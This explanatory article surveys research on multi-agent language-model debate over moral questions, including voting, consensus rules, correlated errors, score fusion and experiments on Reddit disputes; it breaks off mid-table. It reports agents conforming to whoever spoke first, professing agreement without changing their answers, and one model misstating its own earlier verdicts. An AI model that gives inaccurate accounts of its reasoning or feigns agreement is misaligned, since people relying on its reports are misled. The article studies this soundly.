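# How groups of AI agents reach joint ethical judgements: consensus, conformity and deference among equals

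## How several AI agents reach one moral verdict

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give a verdict on a moral question alone. Developers can also put the question to several models, let them read one another's answers, and take a single *joint verdict* from the group. Each participant with its own turn to speak and its own verdict is an *agent*, and several agents may be copies of one model. The *protocol* is the rule for who speaks when, what each agent sees and how the discussion ends.

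Most research on groups of AI agents has aimed at accuracy on tests with known answers, but people have begun to try these groups on contested judgements too. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) lists arbitration, dispute resolution and psychiatric assessment among the uses being explored. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog described a bioethics exercise in which two panels of AI personas debated how to allocate scarce ventilators. Both panels voted four to two for the same lottery scheme, though the makeup of the majority differed.

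### One dispute, four procedures

A 28-year-old man in the UK asked the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" whether he was in the wrong in a dispute with his girlfriend of almost two years. She wants them to visit Disneyland in Florida, where she has been twice, and has called the trip a dealbreaker. He does not want to go, and the trip would use some of his savings for moving house. The forum uses five labels: the poster is at fault (YTA), the other party is (NTA), both are (ESH), nobody is (NAH), or the post gives too little information (INFO).

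Sachdeva and van Nuenen put 1,000 disputes from this forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They published the full three-agent discussion of the Disneyland case under the round-robin procedure. The same agents could have settled the case using any of the other three procedures below.

**Independent votes.** Each agent reads the post and labels it without seeing the other agents' answers, and a program counts the labels. Any agreement therefore comes from the models and the prompt. With three agents, two matching labels would decide the verdict.

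In a synchronous protocol, each agent first labels the case independently. If the labels differ, each agent receives the others' labels and explanations, and all of them answer again at the same time, so no agent has the advantage or disadvantage of speaking first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran this version with two models at a time.

In a round-robin protocol, the agents answer in turn, and each sees what the others wrote earlier in the same round. In the Disneyland discussion, Gemini went first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude read that answer and blamed nobody. GPT read both answers, began by saying it agreed with "Agent 2" (Claude), and also blamed nobody. No agent changed its verdict in the second round. Gemini blamed both partners in the third round and nobody in the fourth. Claude and GPT then repeated their verdict, and the discussion ended in agreement. The two-to-one split after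 round one was not a vote among three independent agents, because only Gemini had answered without seeing another agent's answer.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), two or three copies of one model discussed a dilemma for six rounds. In every round, each agent rated how acceptable a harmful act was, from 1 to 7. Afterwards, each agent reflected privately and gave a final rating. Had the Disneyland discussion ended this way, Gemini would have answered once more with no other agent reading the reply, and a second "nobody is at fault" would have been stronger evidence of its view than the public one. It would still not have been a fresh opinion, because the discussion stays in the text from which the agent works.

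Researchers also combine these procedures. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues collected private votes from five different models and opened the transcript to all of them only when the votes differed. The models then spoke in turn, and the program shuffled the order every round so that no model always went first.

### Equal standing

In all four procedures the agents have equal standing. None can overrule, grade or instruct another, and each verdict counts the same. Many systems work differently. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) includes a judge protocol in which the agents discuss for three rounds and each writes its own solution, then a new agent reads all the solutions and writes the final answer. Such a judge could have returned "both are at fault" in the Disneyland case even though two of the three agents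 had rejected it. Kaesberg's software also offers formats with a moderator. In one of them, the ordinary agents exchange messages only with the moderator, and only the moderator sees everything. The moderator can then influence the verdict without deciding it, because it controls what information the others receive.

Agents with equal standing under the rules do not necessarily have equal influence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work in which agents complied more with high-status personas, and work in which agents dropped correct reasoning in favour of a peer that seemed more capable. *MAEBE* (2025) found that peer pressure influenced how groups of models converged even when a supervisor guided them.

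### When the discussion stops

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared several stopping rules while holding the rest of the discussion fixed. Their agents were copies of Llama 3 with different expert personas, and the tasks were factual or logical. Under the consensus rules, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends when agreement exceeds 50% (majority), exceeds 66% (supermajority) or is unanimous. Majority and supermajority both require two agents in a group of three, since two out of three is 66.7%, but in a group of five a majority requires three agents and a supermajority four.

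Under the voting rules, the agents talk for three turns and then vote. If the vote is tied, they discuss for another round and vote again, up to a limit of five turns. Most discussions finished before the limit, except under approval voting, which lets an agent endorse as many answers as it likes. Under that rule, 59% of discussions produced no agreed answer because the agents tended to endorse every option. This tendency to agree may also help explain why the consensus rules needed only 1.42 rounds on average.

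Designers differ in what they do when agents reach the limit without agreeing. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stop after four rounds and record "no consensus" as a result. In their two-model synchronous debates, this happened in 9% to 17% of disputes, depending on the pair of models. Todorov and colleagues allowed five rounds of debate, after which 53 of their 1,000 dilemmas still had no unanimous answer. Keshmirian and colleagues avoid the problem by running all six rounds whether or not the agents agree and comparing ratings. In Kaesberg's thesis, a vote that never produces a winner defaults to the first agent's solution.

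These details can change the verdict. Under a majority rule, the Disneyland case would have ended after one round, with nobody at fault and one dissent on record. The actual rule, unanimity with a cap of four rounds, gave the same verdict three rounds later, and the result showed no dissent. With a cap of three rounds, there would have been no joint verdict. If that shorter discussion had used the first-agent default, the group would have found both partners at fault, a label that Gemini had just adopted and that Claude and GPT had each argued against.

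Stopping at the first agreement can also produce unanimity by chance, because only agents that disagree get further chances to change their answers. As a made-up example, suppose two agents always give the same verdict and the third gives it at random 30% of the time. The chance that all three match at least once within four rounds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The group would reach unanimity most of the time even though no agent had influenced another.

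### Why did Gemini change its verdict?

Five terms describe what may happen between an agent's first verdict and its last. The right-hand column gives a comparison that would help isolate each one.

| Term | Meaning | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The content of another agent's reasons changes the verdict | Show the others' verdicts with their reasons, then without |
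| Conformity | The verdict shifts towards what others have given, compared with what the agent answers without them | Show the others' verdicts, then show nothing |
| Deference | The agent adopts a verdict because a particular agent gave it | Keep the text and change the name on it |
| Inertia | The agent tends to repeat its own earlier verdict | Hide the agent's earlier verdict from it |
| Instability | The verdict would also have changed on asking again, with no word from others | Ask the same agent again, alone |

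Conformity describes the direction of a change, whereas persuasion and deference describe its cause, so one change can count as both conformity and persuasion. Researchers need to subtract the changes that instability alone would produce before they attribute an effect to the other agents.

Gemini's change of verdict in the Disneyland case fits nearly all of this. In round three it conceded, apparently persuaded, that the girlfriend was entitled to her priorities and had been open about them, as Claude and GPT had argued in round two. But it also faulted the man for not looking harder for a compromise, a criticism that neither of them had made and that developed from its own remarks in round two. Its new verdict, that both were at fault, matched neither of theirs, so a researcher counting switches to a peer's verdict would not include this one.

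Gemini's last step, to "nobody is at fault" (NAH), does count. By then two agents had held that label for three rounds, and only Gemini still disagreed. It credited their arguments for the change, but it also wrote that it was "reverting to NAH", a label it had never given before. Because this explanation misstates Gemini's own record, it is weak evidence of what caused the change.

Deference is just as hard to rule out. GPT wrote in round two that it continued to "side with Agent 2", which sounds like deference, but it also gave reasons, so it may have been persuaded. Only a rerun with the names swapped could show whether GPT would have accepted the same paragraph as readily from Agent 1. GPT's four identical verdicts might reflect inertia, or the later arguments might have given it no reason to change its view.

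Chance can also change a verdict, because the three models ran at a setting (temperature 1) that adds some randomness to every answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had each model judge all the disputes alone. Gemini's solo label matched its first label in the synchronous debates in only about 54% of cases, compared with 71% to 78% for Claude and 85% to 87% for GPT. The solo prompt was worded differently, so the mismatches reflect both randomness and sensitivity to phrasing, but either would change Gemini's verdicts without any influence from its peers.

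In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers to factual questions without peer influence. Starting from the same first answer, they asked each GPT-4o agent again in three separate ways: alone, with its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasons. Agents asked alone changed their answers in 37% of cases. The rate across all questions would be lower, because the study used only questions on which five copies of the model already disagreed. On these questions, attributing every changed answer in an ordinary debate to peer influence would have greatly overstated that influence.

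Statistics can partly substitute for missing reruns. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate inertia as the extra likelihood that an agent gives a label it gave in the previous round, and conformity as the extra likelihood that it gives a label for each time that label has already appeared in the discussion. Both estimates control for the model's general leanings and for the dispute itself. But every verdict in their debates came with an explanation and an agent's number, so their conformity estimate doesn't separate persuasion from deference.

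Polite language can also mislead, because agents may express agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, debated 50 political and social questions. When told to be friendly, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in every type of group, over 92% of the agents' chosen answers were the same at the end as at the beginning. Gemini's three labels in four rounds may therefore be an unusual amount of change for a current model, though opinion questions differ from personal disputes.

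### No answer key

On a factual test, researchers can check whether an agent was right to give way to its peers. Hao and colleagues found 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when asked alone but switched to a peer's answer when shown its peers' answers without their reasons. Of these, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Qian points out that on opinion questions, keeping a position is not necessarily correct and changing it is not necessarily a mistake, so nobody can classify Gemini's change of verdict as correcting or introducing an error.

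In the Disneyland discussion, the agents' first priority, according to the prompt, was to find the "correct verdict". But Sachdeva and van Nuenen had deliberately chosen, out of 3,272 posts, the 1,000 on which human commenters disagreed most, and the researchers had no way to tell which verdict was correct.

Researchers therefore measure substitutes such as consistency, meaning whether an agent gives the same verdict when asked again or cites the same values as the agents it agrees with. Gemini would do poorly on the Disneyland case by this standard, while an agent that always blamed the poster, regardless of the story, would do perfectly.

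Another measure is agreement with people. Todorov and colleagues compare their groups with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. This gives a definite number, but it compares agents that have discussed a case with people who answered alone. A majority of humans can also be wrong, so Todorov and colleagues decline to say that a group has become morally worse when it drifts away from human preferences.

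The remaining option is to pick an ethical theory and score the agents' judgements against it. Keshmirian and colleagues use utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. A higher rating on their scale means an agent is more willing to break a moral rule when more people benefit, for instance by killing one person to save five. The scale can show whether a group's ratings shifted, and in which direction. A utilitarian could welcome a rise, while someone who thinks killing an innocent person is wrong whatever it achieves would find it worrying.

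## Combining moral verdicts by vote or average, without discussion

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number n of voters each pick the correct answer with the same probability p, which is above one half. Their votes are also independent, meaning that one voter's success doesn't change the odds that another succeeds. The majority is then correct with probability

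P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n

Here k is the number of correct voters, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. As n grows, P rises towards 1.

If five agents each independently give a particular answer with probability 0.8, the chance that exactly three give it is 0.2048, exactly four 0.4096, and all five 0.3277, so a majority gives it with probability 0.942. If all five always answer alike, as copies of one model might with the randomness turned off, that probability stays at 0.8. If they answer alike half the time and independently the other half, it is 0.871, halfway between the two.

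This arithmetic holds whether or not the favoured answer is correct. Suppose the five agents each blame the boyfriend in some dispute with probability 0.8. The majority then blames him with probability 0.942. Voting makes the right verdict more likely if he was at fault, but cuts its chance from 0.2 to 0.058 if he wasn't. The developer sees steadier verdicts in both cases.

With more than two labels, as on the Reddit forum, the favoured answer can win without reaching 50%. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group of independent agents will almost always return whichever answer its members are most likely to give. The guarantee applies to groups of more than K/Δ² members, where K is the number of options and Δ is the favourite's lead over the runner-up. With five labels and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 500 agents. The bound is conservative,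 but a group of three can easily return the runner-up.

Whether moral questions have correct answers is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem needs some fact that makes an answer correct, and that this fact can't depend on how the group votes or deliberates. A norm that a society had settled on before the vote would be enough, even if it isn't a timeless moral truth, so a question such as "Would most people in Britain find this acceptable?" meets this requirement. If the correct verdict is simply whatever the agents agree on, the theorem gives no reason to ask five of them rather than one.

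### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents' votes can be correlated even when the agents don't communicate. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, voters who share evidence, concepts or distractions will still tend to be right or wrong together. Language models share a great deal of training text, and in these experiments they usually read the same description of the case.

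Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on seven disputes out of eight, but the wording of the eighth misleads them and they are right only 10% of the time. Each agent is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote among five agents is right 86.9% of the time, and adding more agents can't raise that above 87.5%, the share of disputes that don't mislead them.

*Effective size* measures this loss. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two votes. For the five agents that answer alike half the time, ρ is 0.5. Their combined vote varies as much as that of about 1.7 independent agents, and adding more copies never raises the effective size above 2.

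Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models make the same mistakes. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

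The task in that study closest to moral judgement was rating how well a résumé fitted a job. Compared with human raters, twenty models tended to be too generous or too harsh on the same résumés. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from odd human ratings, which would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

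*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but those that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors. The weaker models may also have reduced its accuracy, since adding less competent voters can hurt a majority even when votes are independent. On moral questions, there would be no accuracy score for identifying the best model to use alone.

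Voting can still help a little when all the voters run on the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers built on one model, each given different context, to sort speakers at city council meetings. Individually they were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have reached about 94%.

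### Fusing scores instead of counting votes

A vote also discards how strongly each agent leans. If three agents rate an act's acceptability at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, a vote rejects the act two to one, while the average of 0.6 accepts it. Todorov and colleagues found that debate can flatten these differences in degree. Averaging takes them into account, but it assumes that every model uses the scale in the same way.

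Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, tried to correct for differences in how models use a rating scale. They took 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" and had GPT-4o-mini condense each to about 100 words. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 13B, all long since superseded, then scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 to 1 without seeing one another's scores. Each model gave five scores per dilemma, for justice, virtue, deontology (whether moral rules permit the act), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The researchers asked the models to represent a wide range of people and estimate how the public would see the behaviour.

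Two things are unknown here: which acts are acceptable under each theory, and how each model tends to score acceptable and unacceptable acts. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known. *Expectation-maximisation* alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess about every model. Yuan and colleagues assumed scores clustered around 0.8 for acceptable acts and 0.2 for unacceptable ones. Each cluster follows a *truncated normal* distribution, a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1.
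2. For each act, work out how likely the four scores would be if the act were acceptable, by multiplying the four models' likelihoods together. Do the same for unacceptable. The first product divided by the sum of the two is the consensus probability that the act is acceptable.
3. Re-estimate each model's two curves using those probabilities as weights. An act with a consensus probability of 0.9 counts 0.9 towards a model's "acceptable" curve and 0.1 towards its "unacceptable" one.
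4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. A consensus probability above 0.5 then counts as a verdict of "acceptable".

The curves ended up much closer together than the starting guess:

| Model | Mean score, acceptable acts | Mean score, unacceptable acts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.40 |

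The method treats a model as more reliable when its two curves are far apart and narrow. Suppose GPT-4o-mini scores an act 0.7, GPT-3.5 scores it 0.5, and Claude and Llama both score it 0.4. The plain average is 0.5, but the published curves give a consensus probability of about 0.85. GPT-3.5's 0.5 counts in the act's favour because that model usually gives unacceptable acts about 0.27, whereas a 0.5 from GPT-4o-mini would have counted against it.

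To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that scored every act 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model's scores matched the group verdict more closely than any real model's did, on all five theories. The real models' scores were close to the middle, so one extreme score often decided the verdict. Under expectation-maximisation, the fake model had almost no influence, because its scores were no higher for acceptable acts than for unacceptable ones.

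Llama was the outlier among the real models. Yuan and colleagues measured agreement with the consensus by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model accepts acts the consensus rejects or rejects acts the consensus accepts. Llama scored 37.7 on deontology and 41.6 on utilitarianism, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 78 on both. To raise Llama's agreement, they gave it new copies of the word pieces that make up "deontology" and "utilitarianism", and a small extra output layer. They trained only that layer and the numbers that represent the new pieces inside the model. The training rewarded predictions close to the consensus and penalised moving the words far from their original meaning. Agreement rose to 59.0 on deontology and 49.8 on utilitarianism.

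Much of the original gap may have come from scores of exactly 0.5, which Yuan and colleagues had counted as "unacceptable". When they counted these as "acceptable" instead, Llama's agreement before any retraining was 56.6 on deontology and 65.6 on utilitarianism. This change therefore raised agreement nearly as much as retraining did on deontology, and much more on utilitarianism.

The gains also depended on which other models were in the group. With a fifth model, Moonshot, in the group, retraining Llama added only about six points on each theory. In a group of four Llama models, retraining the weakest one lowered its agreement. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". But step 2 produces a verdict for every act, however weak the agreement, so a developer who skipped the retraining would have had no such warning.

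### Reliable according to whom?

The method compares each model's scores only with those of the rest of the group, so "reliable" means close to the other models. This can expose a model whose scores are random, but not a mistake that most of the models share, and it penalises a model that avoids the mistake. For example, if three models out of four condemned every broken confidence and the fourth made exceptions for emergencies, the method would rate the three as reliable and treat the fourth's exceptions as noise.

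Yuan and colleagues respond that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct judgements and that they are aiming for coherence, a reference point for people who want one. Measuring closeness to the group isn't circular if that is all they claim to measure. However, they also separate reasonable alternative views from "poor performance", which they attribute to a likely misunderstanding of concepts, and they retrained Llama on that basis. A model's distance from a few others isn't enough to distinguish the two, unless disagreement with one's equals is itself evidence of error, which philosophers dispute.

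They offer the retraining as independent support, arguing that the consensus must contain coherent moral knowledge for a model to learn it. But a model could learn a consistent prejudice just as well, so the retraining's success shows only that the consensus has some pattern.

Another problem is that multiplying likelihoods in step 2 treats the models as independent once the act's true status is fixed. In the example above, entering GPT-4o-mini's 0.7 twice would raise the consensus probability from 0.85 to 0.98, although the second copy adds no information. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the summaries that every model read, which may have tilted the others towards its reading of each case. On four of the five theories, it agreed with the consensus more than any other model did.

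More sophisticated weighting does little to correct errors that judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of nine models that graded other models' answers, and found them worth about 2.2 independent votes. It tried weighting the judges by accuracy, and tried the 1979 version of expectation-maximisation for combining annotators' judgements, which Yuan and colleagues build on. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

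The prompt asked how the public would see each act, so human ratings are a fair outside check. Yuan and colleagues collected them for 400 dilemmas. The fused verdict matched the human ratings in 56% of cases on deontology and 61% on utilitarianism, where chance agreement would be 50%. On the cases that people rated totally moral or totally immoral, agreement rose to 68% and 78%. They report this comparison only for the fused verdict, so it doesn't show whether fusing brought the models closer to people than a plain average would have.

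In one case, a man bought his nephews an Xbox, watched them neglect school for it, and traded it for furniture after several warnings. Both groups of annotators, ten Asian and ten European, found the trade acceptable under both theories, but the fused verdict was "immoral" under both. Yuan and colleagues say that such disagreements can offer "valuable alternative perspectives". They may, but no human rating could count against the method if agreement with people counts in its favour and disagreement counts as a fresh perspective.

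### When majorities contradict each other

People who ask for a moral verdict usually want reasons as well, and voting can produce reasons that don't fit the verdict. Suppose three agents must decide whether it was wrong for someone to reveal a friend's secret. They all agree that revealing it was wrong if and only if there had been a promise to keep it and nobody was in danger, but they disagree about what happened.

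| | Was there a promise? | Was nobody in danger? | Was revealing it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts that there was a promise and that nobody was in danger, and then denies the conclusion that follows from its own rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in three-judge courts, which could find that a valid contract existed and that the defendant had breached it, yet also find the defendant not liable.

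If the group votes only on the conclusion, it finds that the friend did nothing wrong. If it votes on the premises and applies the rule to the results, it finds that the friend did do wrong. Voting on the premises can commit the group to a verdict that no member holds. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each employee rejects a different premise of the case for giving up the rise, so all three oppose it, even though every premise has a two-to-one majority.

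Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose each agent judges each premise correctly with probability 0.8, independently. If revealing the secret really was wrong, voting on the premises gives the correct verdict 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion 70%. If there was a promise but someone was in danger, voting on the conclusion is correct 93% of the time and voting on the premises 91%. An agent calls the act wrong only if it accepts both premises, so a vote on the conclusion leans towards judging the act not wrong. The premises here are plain facts, which fit Condorcet's theorem better than the moral verdict does.

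List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. If a rule accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgements and treats all members and all propositions alike, its group judgements will sometimes leave a question unsettled, contradict one another or omit something that follows from them. Premise-based voting avoids this by treating some propositions as more basic than others. The score-fusing method of Yuan and colleagues handles each moral theory separately, so it could have the same problem if a developer added a rule such as "acceptable overall only if acceptable under every theory".

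### What discussion adds to a vote

Agents A, B and C might resolve their contradiction by discussing the facts. Choi and colleagues tested how much discussion improves on voting alone, using seven benchmarks with answer keys. Five copies of a small model answered each question independently, and the researchers recorded the majority answer. The copies then read one another's answers and revised their own for two to five rounds, after which the researchers took the majority again. The table gives the percentage correct when every copy could see all the others' answers. The last two columns cover one benchmark, in which the model had to guess which of two responses human raters had found more helpful and less harmful.

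| | Qwen2.5 7B, all tests | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests | Qwen, human preferences | Llama, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 52.7 |

Averaged over all seven tests, a vote taken before any discussion scored higher than every standard form of debate. Debate did better only when the researchers stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct, which requires knowing the correct answers in advance. For Qwen, the vote's lead over ordinary debate comes largely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without the arithmetic test, both score about 73%. With a larger Qwen model on two of the tests, voting and the best debates also scored about the same. Overall,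 debate seems to have usually added little to a vote and sometimes made the results worse.

None of the tests used moral dilemmas. The closest was the human-preference test, where debate did better than voting. But all the scores on it were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Llama's three-point gain from debate was a difference of nine answers out of 300.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect no gain from discussion. In their model, each agent holds a degree of belief in every possible answer, counts how many peers gave each one, and shifts its beliefs towards the common ones. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and so do its peers on average. About 60% of the answers it reads will then be correct, so its expected belief stays at 0.6, though individual discussions may move it up or down. A quantity whose expected next value equals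 its present one is called a *martingale*. In the experiments, the average agent's accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. A vote after the discussion can still be worse than one before it, because agents that have copied one another no longer make independent errors.

The proof takes into account only the agents' answers, not their reasons. In the terms of the previous section, its agents can conform but not be persuaded. The assumption behind the result fails if one agent points out a danger that the others had missed and they change their verdicts because of it. That should happen more often when agents have different things to tell one another, and Choi and colleagues found a hint of this. When they gave the copies different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist, two rounds of debate on medical questions scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote.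 The difference is five questions out of 272, and all the copies had the same training despite their different roles.

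## Three models assigning blame in everyday disputes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used 1,000 disputes, including the Disneyland case, to measure which agents give way and when. They ran every pair of their three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the synchronous protocol, and every speaking order of two or three models in the round-robin protocol. These fifteen set-ups produced 15,000 debates. The 2026 revision of their paper adds 15,000 debates involving open models, which anyone can download and run.

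The prompt limited each explanation to two paragraphs, and from the second round on, agents had to respond to one another's points. They were told that agreement would end the debate. In the round-robin protocol, each agent was also told its place in the speaking order.

### When the agents answer at the same time

One post came from a 17-year-old whose father had recently learned he had an adult daughter, Mia, and a young granddaughter. The boy resented their visits, told his father that Mia was probably using him for money, and refused to spend time with them on their next visit. Claude and GPT both blamed the boy in the first round, without seeing each other's answers, and the debate ended there.

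Depending on the pair of models, 53% to 66% of the synchronous debates ended in the first round. Some of this agreement comes from how often each model uses each label. If each model had assigned labels at its usual rates without regard to the case, the pairs would still have agreed on about 36% to 47% of disputes.

The table shows those leanings in the first round of the synchronous debates and when Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model to judge the same posts alone. The ranges span results across different debate partners or repeated runs. The table omits the rare "not enough information" verdicts.

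| | Other party at fault | Poster at fault | Both | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, first round | 79–85% | 4% | 5–9% | 5–8% |
| GPT-4.1, alone | 75–77% | 5–6% | 9–10% | 8–9% |
| Claude 3.7, first round | 55–56% | 11–15% | 21% | 8–12% |
| Claude 3.7, alone | 51–53% | 15% | 17–19% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0, first round | 51–52% | 33–35% | 6–7% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0, alone | 26–27% | 39–40% | 24–25% | 10% |

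GPT sided with the poster in about four out of five disputes, even though these were the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Its verdict against the 17-year-old was therefore unusual.

Before reading any other agent's answer in a debate, Gemini blamed the other party about twice as often as it did alone. Its three solo runs produced almost identical totals, so the difference must come from the debate prompt, not randomness. Comparing Gemini's solo verdicts with a group's final verdicts would make this change look like an effect of the discussion.

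When the models' first verdicts differed, GPT hardly ever changed its own. Its *change-of-verdict rate*, the share of cases in which an agent drops the verdict it gave in the first round, was between 0.6% and 3.1%. The rates for Claude and Gemini were between 28% and 41%.

The agent that didn't change its verdict usually determined the final one, so the final verdicts in debates with GPT were much like GPT's own. Claude's most common change when debating GPT was from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party, while Gemini's was from blaming the poster to blaming the other party. Posters were therefore blamed less in debates that included GPT than they would have been by Claude or Gemini alone.

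Stubbornness also led to deadlock in 9% to 17% of the synchronous debates. Debates between GPT and Gemini had the most deadlocks, typically because GPT kept blaming the other party while Gemini kept blaming the poster.

### When the agents answer in turn

GPT behaved very differently when it could read another model's answer before giving its own. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. With the order reversed, only about 40% did. Gemini also followed whoever spoke before it. When it went second, roughly 90% of debates ended in the first round, whether its partner was Claude or GPT.

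Many of these agreements would have happened anyway, since pairs answering independently agreed on 53% to 66% of disputes. But the increase to 90% means GPT adopted Claude's verdict in roughly three-quarters of the disputes on which they would otherwise have differed. This estimate is rough because it assumes the round-robin prompt didn't itself alter the models' leanings.

Claude may even have moved away from GPT's answers. When Claude went second, the two agreed 40% of the time, less often than any pair did without seeing each other's answers.

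With three agents, almost every round-robin debate ended in consensus, and nearly 90% of the debates that Claude opened ended after one round. When GPT spoke first, Gemini second and Claude third, the group blamed the other party in over 70% of disputes, but this effect disappeared when Gemini and Claude swapped places. A likely explanation is that Gemini tended to repeat GPT's label when it spoke straight after GPT, so Claude faced two agents with the same verdict. When Claude spoke second, Gemini saw a different opinion before it answered.

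Judged by how often the agents agree, round-robin is the best protocol, but much of the extra agreement came from GPT and Gemini repeating what they had just read. A unanimous verdict from a debate that Claude opened therefore reveals little more than Claude's opinion.

GPT resisted Claude's arguments in the synchronous debate but accepted them in the round-robin debate. The instructions about when to change a verdict were essentially the same, so they can't explain the difference. GPT may have been sticking to a label it had already given, since in a synchronous debate it answers before reading anything from Claude, whereas in the round-robin debate it can accept Claude's label without contradicting itself. Another possibility is that the second speaker can end a two-agent debate at once by agreeing, while an agent answering simultaneously can't see the label its partner is about to give.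 Asking GPT for a private label before showing it Claude's answer would help separate these explanations.

Outside ethics, seeing answers from the same round may matter less. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three small models forecast the economic impact of 20 events. Their forecasts converged about as much when the models saw answers from the current round as when they saw only those from the previous round. But the experiment had only 100 runs per protocol and shuffled the speaking order, which would average out the effect of any particular model going first.

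### Measuring inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined the debates in one statistical model, a *multinomial logistic regression*, which predicts the label that an agent will give in each round. It assigns a score to each of the five labels. For agent m judging dispute d, the score of label v is

s(v) = θ(m,v) + φ(d,v) + α(m) × same(v) + γ_prev(m) × n_prev(v) + γ_within(m) × n_within(v)

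The terms are:

- θ(m,v) is the agent's general leaning towards the label. GPT's is high for "other party at fault".
- φ(d,v) is the pull of the dispute itself, which is the same for all the agents. A post describing obvious cruelty by the poster would have a high value for "poster at fault".
- α(m) is the agent's inertia. It counts only when same(v) is 1, which means that the agent gave label v in the previous round. Otherwise same(v) is 0.
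- γ_prev(m) is conformity to earlier rounds, and n_prev(v) is the number of times the label appeared in them.
- γ_within(m) is conformity within a round, and n_within(v) is the number of agents that have already given the label in the current round. In a synchronous debate this number is always zero.

To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for all five labels:

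P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), with u running over the five labels

The odds of a label are its probability divided by the combined probability of all other outcomes, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Adding α or γ to a label's score multiplies its odds by a fixed amount, called the *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| | Agent gave the label in the previous round | Another agent gave it earlier in the same round | Each appearance in earlier rounds |
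|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 | about 1.3 |
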